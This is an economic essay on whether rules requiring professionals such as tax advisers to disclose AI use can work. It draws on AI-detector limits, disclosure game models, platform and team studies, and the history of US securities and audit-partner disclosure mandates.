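### Why an adviser can hardly prove non-use

A client who doubts an adviser's word could run the opinion through an AI detector. Schnell (2026), in *Who Wrote This?*, works out how well the best possible detector could do. Suppose a text is equally likely to come from a human or an AI system, and the detector knows exactly how probable every text is under each. Its error rate is then

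½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. TV is 0 if they are identical and 1 if no text could come from both. At 0.9, the best possible detector is wrong 5% of the time, and better software can't improve on that.

It is even harder to be certain whether AI wrote a single document. A client can be sure from the text that it did only if no human could have written it. An adviser can't use the text of a competent tax opinion to prove that AI didn't write it, because AI could have written the same text.

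Real detectors can do much worse than the ideal. Schnell describes a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English essays that non-native speakers had written without AI. On average, the detectors labeled 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. After ChatGPT enriched the essays' vocabulary, the figure fell to 11.6%, so using AI made the essays less likely to be flagged. Newer tools may be better, and another team built a detector for one standardized exam that separated human essays from ChatGPT's almost perfectly. But that team had a large collection of the same kind of essay to work from, while a client usually has only one opinion to check.

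The wording also shows only some kinds of AI involvement. *Humanly* (2026), which describes a tool that logs how a document was written, points out that a detector can't tell a human draft that AI polished from an AI draft that a human polished. If AI only found the rulings, the prose may contain no trace of it.

Records made during the work are better evidence, but they mostly show what someone did, and Schnell notes that a valid digital signature doesn't establish that a record is complete. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, proposes software that tracks an author's typing, pauses and revisions and certifies at regular intervals that they fall within the normal human range. Cryptography keeps the typing data private, since typing patterns can reveal stress or early Parkinson's disease. Condrey, who works for the company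 Writerslogic, acknowledges that the author controls the computer that gathers the evidence and may want to fake it, which the design makes difficult. But if an adviser asked a chatbot on a phone which rulings apply and then wrote the opinion unaided, the software would still certify the typing as human.

Simply stating that no AI was used may not help the non-user either. According to *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users* (2026), people who think AI use is widespread and useful may find such a denial suspicious.

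### A two-type example

The following model is an original illustration with made-up numbers, simpler than the published models discussed after it. There are two types of adviser, those who used AI and those who didn't. A client who is sure that no AI was involved pays $1,000 for an opinion, and deducts d = $200 if the adviser declares AI. If the adviser says nothing, the client deducts s × d, where s is the share of silent advisers who used AI. A user therefore earns $800 by declaring and $1,000 − $200s by staying silent. Silence gains the difference:

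d − sd = d(1 − s)

Suppose that someone discovers hidden AI use with probability q, and that the user then loses F in fines, refunds or lost business. Hiding costs qF on average, so users declare only if

qF ≥ d(1 − s)

If every adviser who uses AI declares it, no silent adviser has used it and s is 0. Clients then trust silence completely, so hiding AI use is at its most profitable. With d at $200 and q at 5%, F must be at least $4,000 to deter hiding, which is four times the price of the opinion.

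Users can profit from hiding AI use because clients can't tell them from non-users. If non-users could prove for free that they hadn't used AI, they would all do so. Only users would be left in the silent group, so s would be 1, users would gain nothing by staying silent, and no penalty would be necessary.

Suppose 60 of 100 advisers use AI. If the penalty is below $4,000, some of these users, and possibly all, hide it. Each one who hides raises s, so clients pay less to advisers who don't declare AI use, until the remaining users do as well by declaring as by hiding.

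| Penalty F | Users who hide, out of 60 | Share of silent advisers who used AI | Price for a silent adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,600 or less | 60 | 60% | $880 |
| $2,000 | 40 | 50% | $900 |
| $3,000 | about 13 | 25% | $950 |
| $4,000 or more | 0 | 0% | $1,000 |

From the top row to the bottom, each of the 60 users loses $80 and each of the 40 non-users gains $120. Both totals are $4,800, so honest non-users gain exactly what users lose.

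If 95 of the 100 use AI and all of them hide it, s is 0.95 and each gains only $10 by staying silent. A $1,000 penalty, too small to make anyone in the table declare, is now enough to make 80 of the 95 do so. Partial compliance therefore takes a smaller penalty as AI use spreads. Full compliance still takes $4,000, because once all the others have declared, the last user to hide is again hiding among non-users only. As s nears 1, clients also learn almost nothing from a declaration, since they already assume AI use. The people with most at stake are then the five non-users, who earn $810 if all users hide and can't show that they deserve more.

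Enforcement can hurt non-users too, and a regulator should trust a detector less as more advisers comply. If everyone complies, all silent advisers are non-users, so everyone a detector flags is innocent. Suppose the regulator gets its 5% discovery rate by checking one silent opinion in 19 with a detector that is right 95% of the time for both human and AI text. Out of 10,000 silent opinions, it checks about 526 and flags about 26. Each of those 26 advisers owes $4,000 and can't prove they didn't use AI. Schnell makes the same point with classroom essays. If 1% of essays are AI-generated, only about 16% of the essays such a detector flags are AI-generated, compared with 95% if half of all essays are.

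A regulator needs evidence that is more likely to implicate people who used AI than people who didn't. Usage records that the developer keeps and users can't edit would provide it. If they raised q from 5% to 50%, the necessary penalty would fall from $4,000 to $400. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) argues that voluntary norms can't solve the problem in academia, because the burden of disclosure falls on the researcher who discloses while the benefits go to the system as a whole. It calls for mandatory, standardized and verifiable disclosure. In the example, q is 0 for a mandate that nobody can verify, so no penalty would be large enough.

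Any fixed penalty also works worst on the most important documents. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) argues that scholars under-report AI use more as the significance of their work rises, since a disclosure stays on the record and does more damage to a potentially major paper. If tax advice is similar and the deduction on a large merger opinion is $20,000, the penalty has to be $400,000 to deter concealment. A $4,000 fine would then lead advisers to label routine letters honestly but not to disclose AI use in the most important opinions.

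### When AI use is good news

Some recipients deduct nothing for declared AI use. *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026) found no detectable penalty when code reviewers who were used to AI learned that a colleague had used it. If d is 0, users lose nothing by declaring, so a mandate needs little enforcement.

If clients pay $100 extra for AI-assisted work, people who used AI say so, and clients correctly infer that those who say nothing did not use it. Non-users, rather than users, then have a reason to lie. A false claim of use is easier to catch than a false denial because clients can ask for the prompts. But trivial use still counts as use, so an adviser could paste a finished opinion into a chatbot, ignore the comments and truthfully claim the premium.

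Companies are similarly tempted to exaggerate their use of AI to investors, a practice known as AI-washing. *Detecting Corporate AI-Washing via Cross-Modal Semantic Inconsistency Learning* (2026) argues that generative AI has made sophisticated claims about technology so easy to write that investors can no longer use them to tell whether a company's competence is real. Requiring companies to disclose only whether AI was involved would not address this problem.

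Many users don't know whether their client would see AI use as good or bad. In *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), freelancers mostly disclosed AI use only if a client asked, and clients who discussed it beforehand typically conveyed just "a general vibe" about whether they welcomed it. A freelancer who judges this correctly can disclose to the clients who like AI and keep quiet with the rest. The average deduction is therefore a poor guide to the right penalty. If half of clients deduct $200 and half add $100, the average deduction is $50, which suggests a penalty of $1,000. But a user who can tell the two groups apart still gains $200 by hiding AI use from a client who would deduct, so the penalty has to stay at $4,000.

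The example also assumes that advisers have already decided whether to use AI, but a disclosure rule may change that decision. For *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2026) hired 450 US remote workers to categorize images with AI recommendations. An evaluator's feedback affected their chance of a contract extension. Workers adopted the recommendations less often when the evaluator could see how much they relied on them, and their performance fell. An adviser who saves $150 of time by using AI would likewise stop using it to avoid a $200 deduction, even if the AI made the opinion more accurate.

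### When a platform gains from requiring disclosure

In *When Is Self-Disclosure Optimal?*, Wu, Zhang and Mehra (2026) model creators who choose both whether to use AI and whether to disclose it. The creators publish on a platform such as YouTube, which keeps a share r of what their work earns. Human-made work has quality 1 and costs c to produce. AI-made work has quality v, which can be above or below 1, and costs δc, where δ is between 0 and 1. Viewers value work labeled as AI-made at a fraction f of its quality. This fraction is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across creators, because some audiences care much more than others about authenticity.

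The platform has a detector that is right with probability β, which is above one half. It can rely on the detector alone, labeling whatever AI work it catches and charging no penalty. Or it can require creators to label their own AI work. A creator whom it then catches hiding AI pays a penalty p and also loses viewers' trust, so that they value the work at fkv, with k below 1. The creator's profit depends on the choice:

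| Creator's choice | Detector only | Required self-disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Work by hand | (1 − r) − c | (1 − r) − c |
| Use AI and say nothing | (1 − r)[βfv + (1 − β)v] − δc | (1 − r)[β(fkv − p) + (1 − β)v] − δc |
| Use AI and declare it | not applicable | (1 − r)fv − δc |

Under the disclosure rule, creators whose viewers most dislike AI don't use it, and those whose viewers hardly mind it use it and declare it. If the penalty is low enough, a group in between uses AI and hides it.

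Wu and colleagues draw their charts with r = 0.3, c = 0.5, β = 0.6 and k = 0.8. The results below come from their formulas with those values, assuming that AI work is as good as human work (v = 1) and costs 60% less (δ = 0.4). With the detector alone, 71% of creators use AI and the platform misses 40% of what they make. With required disclosure, 43% use AI and all of them declare it. A penalty of about 17% of what a human-made video earns is enough to stop anyone from hiding AI use. Requiring disclosure raises the platform's income by 7%, because creators with skeptical audiences go back to working by hand and keep more of their viewers, but it lowers creators' total profit by 14%.

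The main finding is that the platform gains from requiring disclosure only when AI's quality and its cost advantage are both intermediate. In the same example, the platform gains when AI quality, v, is between about 0.57 and 1.44. Below that range, nobody uses AI, so there is nothing to disclose. Above it, labels make viewers undervalue work that is much better than what people would make by hand. If AI work is 20% better than human work, the platform gains only if AI cuts production costs by between 28% and 91%. When the saving is smaller, creators use AI mainly where viewers accept it, and labels only reduce its appeal. When the saving is larger, AI is so cheap that many creators keep using it even with skeptical audiences, so viewers disapprove but little human work returns to the platform.

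If the platform does require disclosure, its best penalty for hiding AI use changes as AI improves. At first, the best penalty is high enough to deter all hiding. With better AI, the best penalty allows some hiding, because one high enough to stop everyone would also discourage creators from making good AI work. Eventually the best penalty is zero. By then a more accurate detector reduces the platform's profit, which suggests that a platform can't always be trusted to improve detection on its own.

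Creators as a group lose wherever the disclosure rule has any effect. Those who would work by hand with or without the rule earn the same as before, so the loss falls on people who use AI or would have used it. The rule always increases the share of content that viewers can correctly identify, but it raises average quality only if AI work is worse than human work.

Human creators get no benefit because viewers in the model never draw conclusions from a missing label. They value undetected AI work in full, as if s in the two-type example were fixed at 0. If viewers did discount unlabeled work, the rule would raise human creators' earnings, just as it raised the price for the 40 non-users, and creators' total loss would shrink or disappear. Wu and colleagues also assume that a human creator whom the detector wrongly flags can prove they didn't use AI through a free appeal, but non-users don't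 have that proof.

The platform setting is also very different from high-stakes work. Viewers in the model respond to a video's quality, and nobody is later harmed by an error they couldn't see. Creators can't improve AI work by checking it. The platform chooses the rule that maximizes its commission, which is a poor objective for a court or a medical regulator.

Outside the models too, a disclosure rule changes which work people give to AI, and it raises quality when AI work is cheap but worse. Unchecked AI drafting of professional documents probably fits that description. Carefully checked AI drafting costs more and may well be better than unaided work, so a rule that labels both the same way would discourage the good practice along with the bad.

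### When a team shares the blame

The models so far assume that one person decides alone, but several people usually work on a consulting report or a scientific paper. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) models how a team decides whether to disclose its AI use. Readers know who ran the tool when a sole author discloses, but if four authors write "we used AI", each has only a one-in-four chance of being the person who ran it. Coauthors can therefore share the stigma of disclosing, while each bears the full discomfort of hiding AI use.

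In the letters of the two-type example, with n authors and with b for that discomfort, each author's net gain from disclosing is

b − (d/n)(1 − s)

With one author, this is the earlier condition with b in place of the expected penalty qF. Teams differ in how much silence bothers them, and those with b above some cutoff t disclose. The cutoff has to be consistent with what readers believe about silent papers, which in turn depends on how many teams hide. Let π be the share of teams that used AI and G(t) the share of teams whose b is below t. Then s = πG(t) / [1 − π + πG(t)], and the cutoff solves

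n × t × [1 − π + πG(t)] = d(1 − π)

The left side rises steadily from zero as t increases, so exactly one cutoff works. A larger n also raises the left side, so the cutoff is lower and more teams disclose. For example, if half of teams use AI, d is 1 and b is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 38% of the sole authors who used AI disclose it, compared with 63% of pairs and 79% of teams of four.

Fourie tested this prediction on economics working papers and found that it failed. Sole authors disclosed AI use more often than teams of any size. When Fourie compared papers by the same economist, which removes lasting differences in people's habits, the gap disappeared and no team size differed significantly from working alone. Fourie also tested a simpler account in which each coauthor independently prompts a disclosure with the same probability. That account failed too, because it predicts that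 larger teams disclose much more often than they do. Most of the variation in disclosure comes from three or four of the 24 paper series, so the evidence can't explain much about why disclosure varies.

Teams may not decide the way the model assumes. Fourie notes that if authors have different attitudes and all must agree, a larger team contains more possible objectors. If each author has an independent 20% chance of objecting, a sole author discloses 80% of the time and a team of four only 41%. An accounting firm may work like this if the partner, the manager and the client team can each strike out a sentence about AI.

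The result matters for how a rule assigns responsibility. Fourie's data give little reason to think that letting a firm disclose collectively, as a way to reduce resistance, makes people more forthcoming. Naming the person who ran the AI would concentrate the stigma on that person again and might lead people to hide their use. Fourie suggests an experiment that holds an AI-assisted task fixed and varies only whether the disclosure names the operator or is made on behalf of the whole team.

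### Asking for other evidence

A recipient who can't rely on declarations can ask for evidence that is harder to produce with AI. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models applicants who may use AI on a written application without the employer knowing. AI saves weaker applicants the most effort, so a slightly better letter no longer shows ability. Stronger applicants have to write a much better letter or offer something else, such as a supervised work trial. Vaccari notes that if the employer could observe AI use, the way an applicant produced the letter would itself become a signal. Similarly, a believable declaration would make the way a tax opinion was produced a signal to its recipient.

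If a tax adviser doesn't declare whether they used AI, the client can question them about the work. Schnell recommends this for students, since an instructor can ask where a quotation came from or change an assumption and see whether the argument still holds. An adviser who never opened a cited ruling would have trouble explaining it, whether AI or a junior colleague found it. Questioning tests whether someone checked the work, but it takes time and some knowledge of tax, which many clients lack.

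## What securities mandates did

Unraveling should be most likely to work on a stock exchange, because professional investors study company accounts and have good reason to treat silence as bad news. Until the 1930s, US federal law let most companies decide what to publish. It then required disclosure, and economists have argued ever since about what the change achieved.

### What companies told investors before 1934

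Many companies disclosed financial information before a federal rule required it. *The Information Content of Corporate Earnings* (Binz and Graham, 2022) uses accounts from a large sample of New York Stock Exchange companies from 1930 to 1938. It cites earlier research that found 92% of the companies that published accounts voluntarily had already hired an auditor. But 41% of the companies in its own sample left out their sales in 1933. *Does Securities Regulation Matter?* (Zhao, Li and Xu) found remarkably low disclosure rates for other basic items too, including taxes and the cost of goods sold.

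Binz and Graham found that older and more profitable companies were more likely to withhold their sales, as were companies with conflicts over control, such as those controlled by a voting trust. Profitable companies may have wanted to hide their sales from rivals, and entrenched insiders may not have cared what outside shareholders thought. Investors who assumed the worst about every company that withheld its sales would therefore have undervalued some good ones.

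States had their own securities laws, but companies could move their legal home to a lenient state, and the officials who enforced the laws lacked money and expertise. The New York Stock Exchange began requiring audited accounts in July 1933, but only from newly listed companies.

After the 1929 crash, Congress passed the Securities Act of 1933, which covered companies selling new securities, and the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which covered companies whose shares were already trading. The 1934 act also created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Officers who hid or misstated important facts became liable to investors, and the burden of proof fell on the company. In its first four years the SEC won permanent injunctions against 657 firms and individuals, and federal prosecutors secured 403 convictions. The share of companies that did not disclose their sales fell from 40% in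 1934 to 22% in 1936 and 6% in 1938.

Businesses fought the new laws, but Seligman (1983), in *The Historical Need for a Mandatory Corporate Disclosure System*, found that virtually none of the New Deal critics questioned the need for compulsory disclosure. They attacked the provisions that let investors sue, and later the waiting period before a company could sell its securities, arguing that these made it harder to raise capital. According to a 1983 study that Binz and Graham cite, share prices fell and bond prices rose on news that made the 1934 law more likely to pass, which is consistent with lenders expecting to benefit and shareholders expecting to bear the cost.

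Companies seem to have worried less about publishing sales figures than about being sued over wrong ones. Professional firms may well respond the same way to AI disclosure rules, accepting a line on the cover page but fighting any clause that lets clients sue over it.

### The dispute over whether the rules helped

George Stigler, an economist at Chicago, published the first serious critique in 1964. He tracked the prices of large new industrial share issues from 1923–28 and 1949–55 for five years, relative to the market. (A share that rose 50% while the market doubled counted as down 25%.) If disclosure had protected buyers from overpriced shares, the later issues should have done better. Stigler concluded that the SEC had made no important difference.

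Seligman, who defends the mandate, points out that Stigler's first tabulation contained many errors. Irwin Friend and Edward Herman corrected them and found that the later issues did better on average in all five years after sale. Stigler's own recalculation gave four years out of five, though some of the differences were not statistically significant. Prices of the later issues also varied less. Stigler thought the SEC had simply kept risky companies out of the market, while Friend and Herman thought that investors who could see the risks had become less willing to buy them.

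Stigler's design could not settle this. A depression and a world war separate his two samples, so many factors besides the SEC could explain any difference between them.

George Benston's 1973 study made a better comparison, between companies that had reported their sales before 1934 and companies that had not, over the same years. It found no significant change in the risk or returns of one group relative to the other. Critics replied that the groups were too alike, because all 193 companies that withheld their sales had published their net income and balance sheets. Easterbrook and Fischel reviewed the research in 1984 and found no good evidence that the rules were beneficial, harmful, or very costly.

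Zhao and colleagues dealt with the problem of similar groups by scoring each company's accounts as a whole and comparing the worst tenth with the best tenth. Between 1932 and 1936, company-specific share price volatility fell about 10% more for the worst tenth. The sample includes only companies that traded both before and after the law, so an exodus of risky companies cannot have caused the drop. However, the effect is smaller for total volatility, and a less volatile share price isn't necessarily more accurate.

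Binz and Graham tested more directly whether accounts had become more useful. They measured how far a share price moved, for a given earnings surprise, in the three days around the announcement. Investors react more strongly to numbers they trust. After the law took effect, the reaction grew more for companies that had previously withheld their sales figures than for the others.

Companies began reporting sales only gradually, but investors' reactions strengthened at once and then stayed about the same, so missing sales figures were probably not investors' main problem. Investors seem to have trusted everything these companies reported more once somebody could punish false reports, and the change was larger in industries and states where the SEC enforced the law more. This suggests that enforcement mattered more than any particular item on a form, although Binz and Graham could not completely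 separate the two.

They also could not determine whether the law was worth its cost. They cite an estimate that complying with SEC rules directly cost $1 billion in 1980, when companies spent about $2 billion voluntarily distributing information to investors. Paperwork therefore seems to be a modest part of the total cost. Disclosure may cost companies more by informing their rivals, but that cost is hard to measure.

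### Companies that left instead of disclosing

Later rules extended the 1934 requirements to smaller companies whose shares traded "over the counter," through dealers instead of on an exchange. In 1964 Congress applied the requirements to those with more than $1 million in assets and more than 500 shareholders. Exchange-listed companies already had to disclose, so researchers could use them as a comparison group.

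Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen (2006), in *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments*, found that shares of the newly covered companies that the law affected most earned about 3.5% more than market movements would predict. This gain came in the weeks around the announcement that the companies had begun to comply. Since these shareholders also bore the cost of compliance, the gain suggests that they valued the rules on balance.

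Robert Battalio and colleagues doubted this in 2011. They found that most of these companies had already been filing accounts with the dealers' association, so the law may have changed less than it seemed. They also found that more companies moved to the New York Stock Exchange afterwards, so the exchange, an incumbent, gained from regulation of its competitors.

A 1999 rule required every company quoted on the OTC Bulletin Board, an electronic system where dealers quoted many small stocks, to file current financial reports. Companies that refused lost their place, but dealers could still quote them on the Pink Sheets, a less visible system. When removals began, a broker told the Los Angeles Times, in *NASD to Begin Delisting Certain Bulletin Board Stocks*, that the plan would do little about fraud because fraudulent companies would do whatever it took to stay listed.

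Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the rule imposed significant costs on smaller companies, forcing them off the OTC Bulletin Board. Companies that stayed and began to file became easier to trade. Companies that had already been filing also gained higher share prices and a permanent improvement in liquidity, even though they had published nothing new. Investors probably trusted the whole board more once the companies that didn't file had gone.

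The SEC went further in 2021, barring dealers from publishing quotes for companies that did not make current information public. Bartlett and Honigsberg, in *When Disclosure Pays*, studied more than 3,000 securities whose issuers were not disclosing when the SEC announced the rule. About 800 issuers started to disclose by the deadline, and the rest lost their public quotes. For the securities that lost quotes, the average number of dealers making a market fell from nearly six to under three, and the share with both a buying and a selling price dropped from roughly 90% to under 15%.

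Shares in companies that chose to disclose beat the market by 19.5% over three days. But shares in companies that reported no revenue or widening losses rose too, so investors were probably rewarding companies largely for keeping a public quote. The 19.5% therefore can't be used to estimate the value of the information itself.

Nearly three-quarters of the companies accepted that damage rather than publish. Insiders made that decision, and outside shareholders were left with shares they could hardly sell. A court or a journal could likewise refuse professional work that lacks a statement about AI. Whether that helps recipients depends on where the refused work goes. A tax adviser who dislikes the rule can't easily leave the profession, but a client who finds advisers who disclose too expensive can go to an unlicensed preparer or ask a chatbot.

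### Secrets and bad news

In all of these disputes, the risk of helping competitors has been an accepted excuse for not disclosing. The best evidence on it comes from contracts. American public companies have to file their important contracts, but they may black out details such as prices and deadlines if disclosure would cause competitive harm and the details are not material to investors. The two conditions are hard to meet together, because a price that would be useful to a rival is often useful to investors too.

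*Redacting Proprietary Information at the Initial Public Offering* (Boone, 2016) covers 2,199 companies that went public between 1996 and 2011. About 40% redacted information. The companies that did tended to be younger, spend more on research, have venture capital backing and operate in competitive industries, as one would expect of companies with secrets worth protecting.

Redaction cost the companies that used it money. A company's shares usually rise on the first day of trading, which means the company sold them too cheaply. The average rise in the sample was about 21%, and it was about seven percentage points larger for companies that redacted, other things being equal. On a $100 million offering, that is another $7 million for the buyers. Over the next three years, though, the redacting companies were more profitable than others in their industry and their sales grew faster. Their insiders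 also sold shares more slowly, as they would if they knew the hidden terms were good.

Some companies also hide bad news. Verrecchia and Weber's *Redacted Disclosure* (2006) found that companies redact more in competitive industries, as the cost explanation predicts, but also when they are losing money. Dichu Bao, Yongtae Kim and Lixin Su describe a way to tell the two motives apart in *Do Firms Redact Information from Material Contracts to Conceal Bad News?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. Short sellers, who bet that a share price will fall, often learn the same bad news that managers know. The researchers removed the short selling that ordinary reasons could explain and treated the rest as a sign of hidden trouble. Companies with high levels of this unexplained short selling asked to redact more in the next quarter, and those that did later performed worse. Companies that redacted when the level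 was low later performed better.

The two kinds of redaction look identical on the page. Companies also redact for reasons that don't involve rivals. Yoo (2019), in *Do Firms Leave Workers in the Dark Before Wage Negotiations?*, found that companies redact more when union contracts are about to expire. Revealing information before wage talks is a proprietary cost of a sort, but a company would be less eager to mention it to a regulator.

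Until 2019, a company needed the SEC's approval to redact contracts it filed, but since then it has been able to redact them without asking. Thompson, Urcan and Yoon (2022), in *Do Companies Redact Material Information From Confidential SEC Filings?*, found that companies redacted more often after the change, and that the extra insider trading that follows redacted contracts grew. An AI disclosure rule will need some protection for trade secrets, such as a firm's prompts or the design of its review process. The contract evidence suggests that firms that had not checked their AI drafts would also claim this protection unless somebody reviewed the claims.

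Even a real proprietary cost is often only a transfer between parties, like the discount that clients demand once they know AI was used. Georgiev, in *Disclosure as a Corporate Governance Tool*, points out that the companies bearing these costs supply the most prominent evidence in any debate over disclosure, so regulators give the costs more attention than they deserve.

### Claims to investors about AI

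No SEC rule specifies what companies must report about their use of AI, according to Mayer Brown's *Market Trends 2025/26* (2026). General rules still apply, so a company must not mislead investors and has to report AI matters that are material to them. Any other disclosure about AI is voluntary. *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI*, by Yang Cao, Miao Liu and colleagues on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a search of annual reports for AI terms, with ChatGPT classifying each passage. The share of companies that mentioned AI rose from 2.36% in 2010 to 20.02% in 2023.

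Companies were more likely to mention AI if they had more AI-skilled staff or were larger, younger or more highly valued. Those that mentioned it went on to grow faster and invest more, and their share prices became more volatile, so the statements carry some information on average. But companies that were going to grow anyway may also be more likely to write about AI, and the four-fifths that didn't mention it in 2023 could have had no AI, trivial AI or a great deal that they preferred not to disclose.

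Securities regulators worry mainly about AI washing, and shareholders have started to sue over companies' claims about AI. *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk* (Pao, Brien and Quinn, 2026) cites a count of 16 AI-related securities class actions filed in 2025, 7% more than in 2024 and 129% more than in 2023.

The main example is the case against General Motors and Cruise, its driverless taxi company. Cruise executives had described the cars both as "fully driverless" and as having "Level 4 autonomy." In March 2025 a federal court let key claims go forward, though it has not decided whether anyone committed fraud. It held that investors would take "fully driverless" to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4" has a technical definition in an industry standard, so that claim could be false. Cruise's public account of a 2023 accident also suggested that the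 car had stopped on impact, when it had dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The court compared that account with the fuller one Cruise had to give regulators.

Pao and his coauthors, who are lawyers at a firm that advises companies, conclude that executives are safer using plain, nontechnical language. That is good legal advice but bad for investors. Companies that are liable for false statements but aren't required to state anything specific benefit from being vague. If a professional rule only punished false claims about AI, many opinions would probably be described as "prepared with the support of innovative technology." A rule would have to define a few terms, such as "a named person read every cited source," before anyone could identify a false claim.

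The SEC is unlikely to write such definitions soon. It began a general review of its disclosure rules in January 2026, and in May it proposed letting companies report twice a year instead of quarterly, applying the full requirements to fewer companies, and withdrawing its climate disclosure rules. Georgiev argues that such reviews tend to favor cutting rules because companies can quantify a rule's costs but nobody can quantify its benefits.

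### Why the same firm overclaims and underclaims

Companies boast to investors about AI while freelancers and advisers keep it from clients. Both follow from who gets the money that AI saves.

In a hypothetical example, a listed advisory firm sells 10,000 opinions a year at $1,000 each, and AI saves it $150 on each one. If clients don't know, the firm earns an extra $1.5 million a year, and investors who value it at ten times its annual profit will pay $15 million more for it. If every client finds out and pays $200 less per opinion, the firm earns $500,000 a year less than it did without AI. So its managers would like shareholders to hear about the AI and clients not to. They also have a reason to announce savings that don't exist, since investors, like clients, can't see how the firm drafts its opinions.

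A firm that uses little AI gains by exaggerating its use to investors, while a firm that uses a lot gains by not telling clients. Penalizing only exaggeration would do nothing to make the second firm disclose its use.

A general counsel can read a firm's public annual report before hiring it and compare it with what the firm tells clients. Pao and colleagues expect plaintiffs to make similar comparisons as state laws force developers to publish more about their systems. The comparison has limited value for a client, because an annual report describes a whole company and doesn't show whether AI drafted a particular opinion. Many law and accounting firms are also partnerships that don't file annual reports.

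### When investors read with AI

Investors increasingly have software read company reports for them. *Voluntary Disclosure, Misinformation, and AI Information Processing* presents a model in which this hinders unraveling, because the AI may report a disclosure that a silent company never made. Software should otherwise make silence easier to spot, since the AI in the model never misses a real disclosure, whereas human readers can.

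In the example of the ten advisers, nine reveal their scores and clients pay 10 to the one who stays silent. Suppose that one time in four, a client's AI invents a score for a silent adviser by picking at random from the nine real ones, which average 60. A silent adviser can then expect ¼ × 60 + ¾ × 10 = 22.5, so the adviser who scores 20 does better by keeping quiet. Clients who know this happens will also trust genuine scores a little less, which makes revealing them less worthwhile.

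To test the model, the paper compares forecasts that companies issued between 2021 and 2023, before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Some companies were covered by financial analysts with technical training, who presumably adopted AI sooner. After the launch, these companies issued fewer forecasts relative to the others, a drop equal to 19.8% of the average rate. The two groups' forecast rates had moved together before the launch and diverged one quarter after it. The drop was larger for companies with foreign operations, where there is more unrelated material to cause AI errors. Analysts covering the affected companies also reacted less to the forecasts they did receive.

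It is less clear whether invented facts caused the drop. A technical degree is only a rough stand-in for an analyst's use of AI, and the companies such analysts follow may have had other reasons to avoid forecasts in 2023, when AI was making their own prospects harder to predict. The paper reports that ChatGPT 3.5, asked about company forecasts 10,000 times, often made them up, particularly for companies that had given none. But that model is long out of date, and the problem may have shrunk as models improved.

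Georgiev cites research showing that companies have also adapted to software readers by avoiding words that algorithms, rather than people, score as negative. A client who has a chatbot summarize an adviser's terms of engagement may face a similar problem, since the adviser can word a disclosure about AI so that the summary omits it.

### What carries over to professional work

The securities evidence supports an enforced mandate more than a mandate alone. Investors reacted to the 1934 law before most of the missing sales figures appeared, apparently because publishing false accounts had become dangerous. To get the same effect, a bar association or tax authority would have to focus more on catching false statements about AI use and checking than on adding a box to a form.

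Disclosures of AI use are harder to verify than the financial disclosures the SEC requires. An auditor can check a sales figure by adding up the invoices again, but cannot recompute how much of a legal argument came from a chatbot. A reviewer's checks are somewhat easier to document, because the reviewer can record which rulings they opened and when. A rule requiring people to disclose their review would therefore be closer to the accounting model than a rule requiring them to disclose their use of AI.

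Investors who never read an annual report still benefit from it, because people who do read it trade on what they learn and move the share price. Nothing similar helps the company owner who buys one tax opinion. A corporate client with tax lawyers on staff may work out that an adviser doesn't check AI drafts, and may take its business elsewhere or ask for a lower fee, but it will do so in private, and the owner will pay the same $1,000.

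Liability also works faster in securities markets. When a company's false statement comes to light, its share price falls that day, thousands of investors can measure their loss, and one lawyer can represent them all. A client who finds an error in an opinion is usually alone and has to show that it came from the failure to disclose or check, not an ordinary mistake. Lawmakers could narrow that gap by putting the burden of proof on the party that kept the records, as Congress did in 1934.

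## What auditors' disclosure rules did

Investors trust a company's accounts partly because an outside auditor has approved them, but they can't check the auditor's work. Part of an audit may come from people they have never heard of, such as a firm in another country. Since 2017, American audit firms have had to name the partner who led each audit of a public company and the other firms that took part. This is the closest older parallel to a rule requiring disclosure of AI involvement.

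### From a signature to a form

In the United States, the partner in charge signs an audit report with the firm's name. In 2008 an advisory committee to the US Treasury suggested considering a rule requiring partners to sign their own names. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, raised the idea in 2009. It expected partners to take more care if they signed personally, and investors to benefit from knowing who was responsible.

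Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What's in a Name?*, recount the dispute that followed. The Council of Institutional Investors, which represents large shareholders, supported requiring the partner's signature. The large accounting firms replied that this would not improve audits, because partners already had reputations to protect and regulators watching them. They also said that naming one person would mislead investors, because an audit is a team effort. They worried most about lawsuits, since a partner who feared personal liability might order unnecessary procedures that clients would pay for.

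The board made concessions in stages. Its 2011 proposal dropped the signature requirement and instead put the partner's name in a sentence of the audit report. But companies include audit reports in the documents they file to sell shares, and anyone named in those documents may have to give consent and may be liable for errors. In 2015 the board moved the name to Form AP, a separate document that the audit firm files with the board. The accounting firms generally accepted this, though they still denied that it would make partners more accountable. The investors' council was disappointed because the name would not be in the audit report, which investors read.

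The US Chamber of Commerce still wanted a guarantee that the rule would have no effect on liability. According to the SEC's *Order Granting Approval of Proposed Rules* (2016), the board had tried to limit the legal risk but would not abandon a useful rule just because it could not guarantee this. Much like companies in the 1930s, the accounting firms had objected more to the risk of lawsuits than to disclosure itself.

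Form AP gives the partner's name and a ten-digit number that distinguishes partners with similar names. It also lists any other firm that did at least 5% of the work, with its location and share of audit hours. For smaller contributors, the auditor reports only how many there were and their combined share. The form is usually due within 35 days after the audit report first appears in a company's SEC filing.

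### Whether naming the partner improved audits

British audit partners have had to sign audit reports in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, using American and other European companies as controls. They found that audit quality and audit fees both rose.

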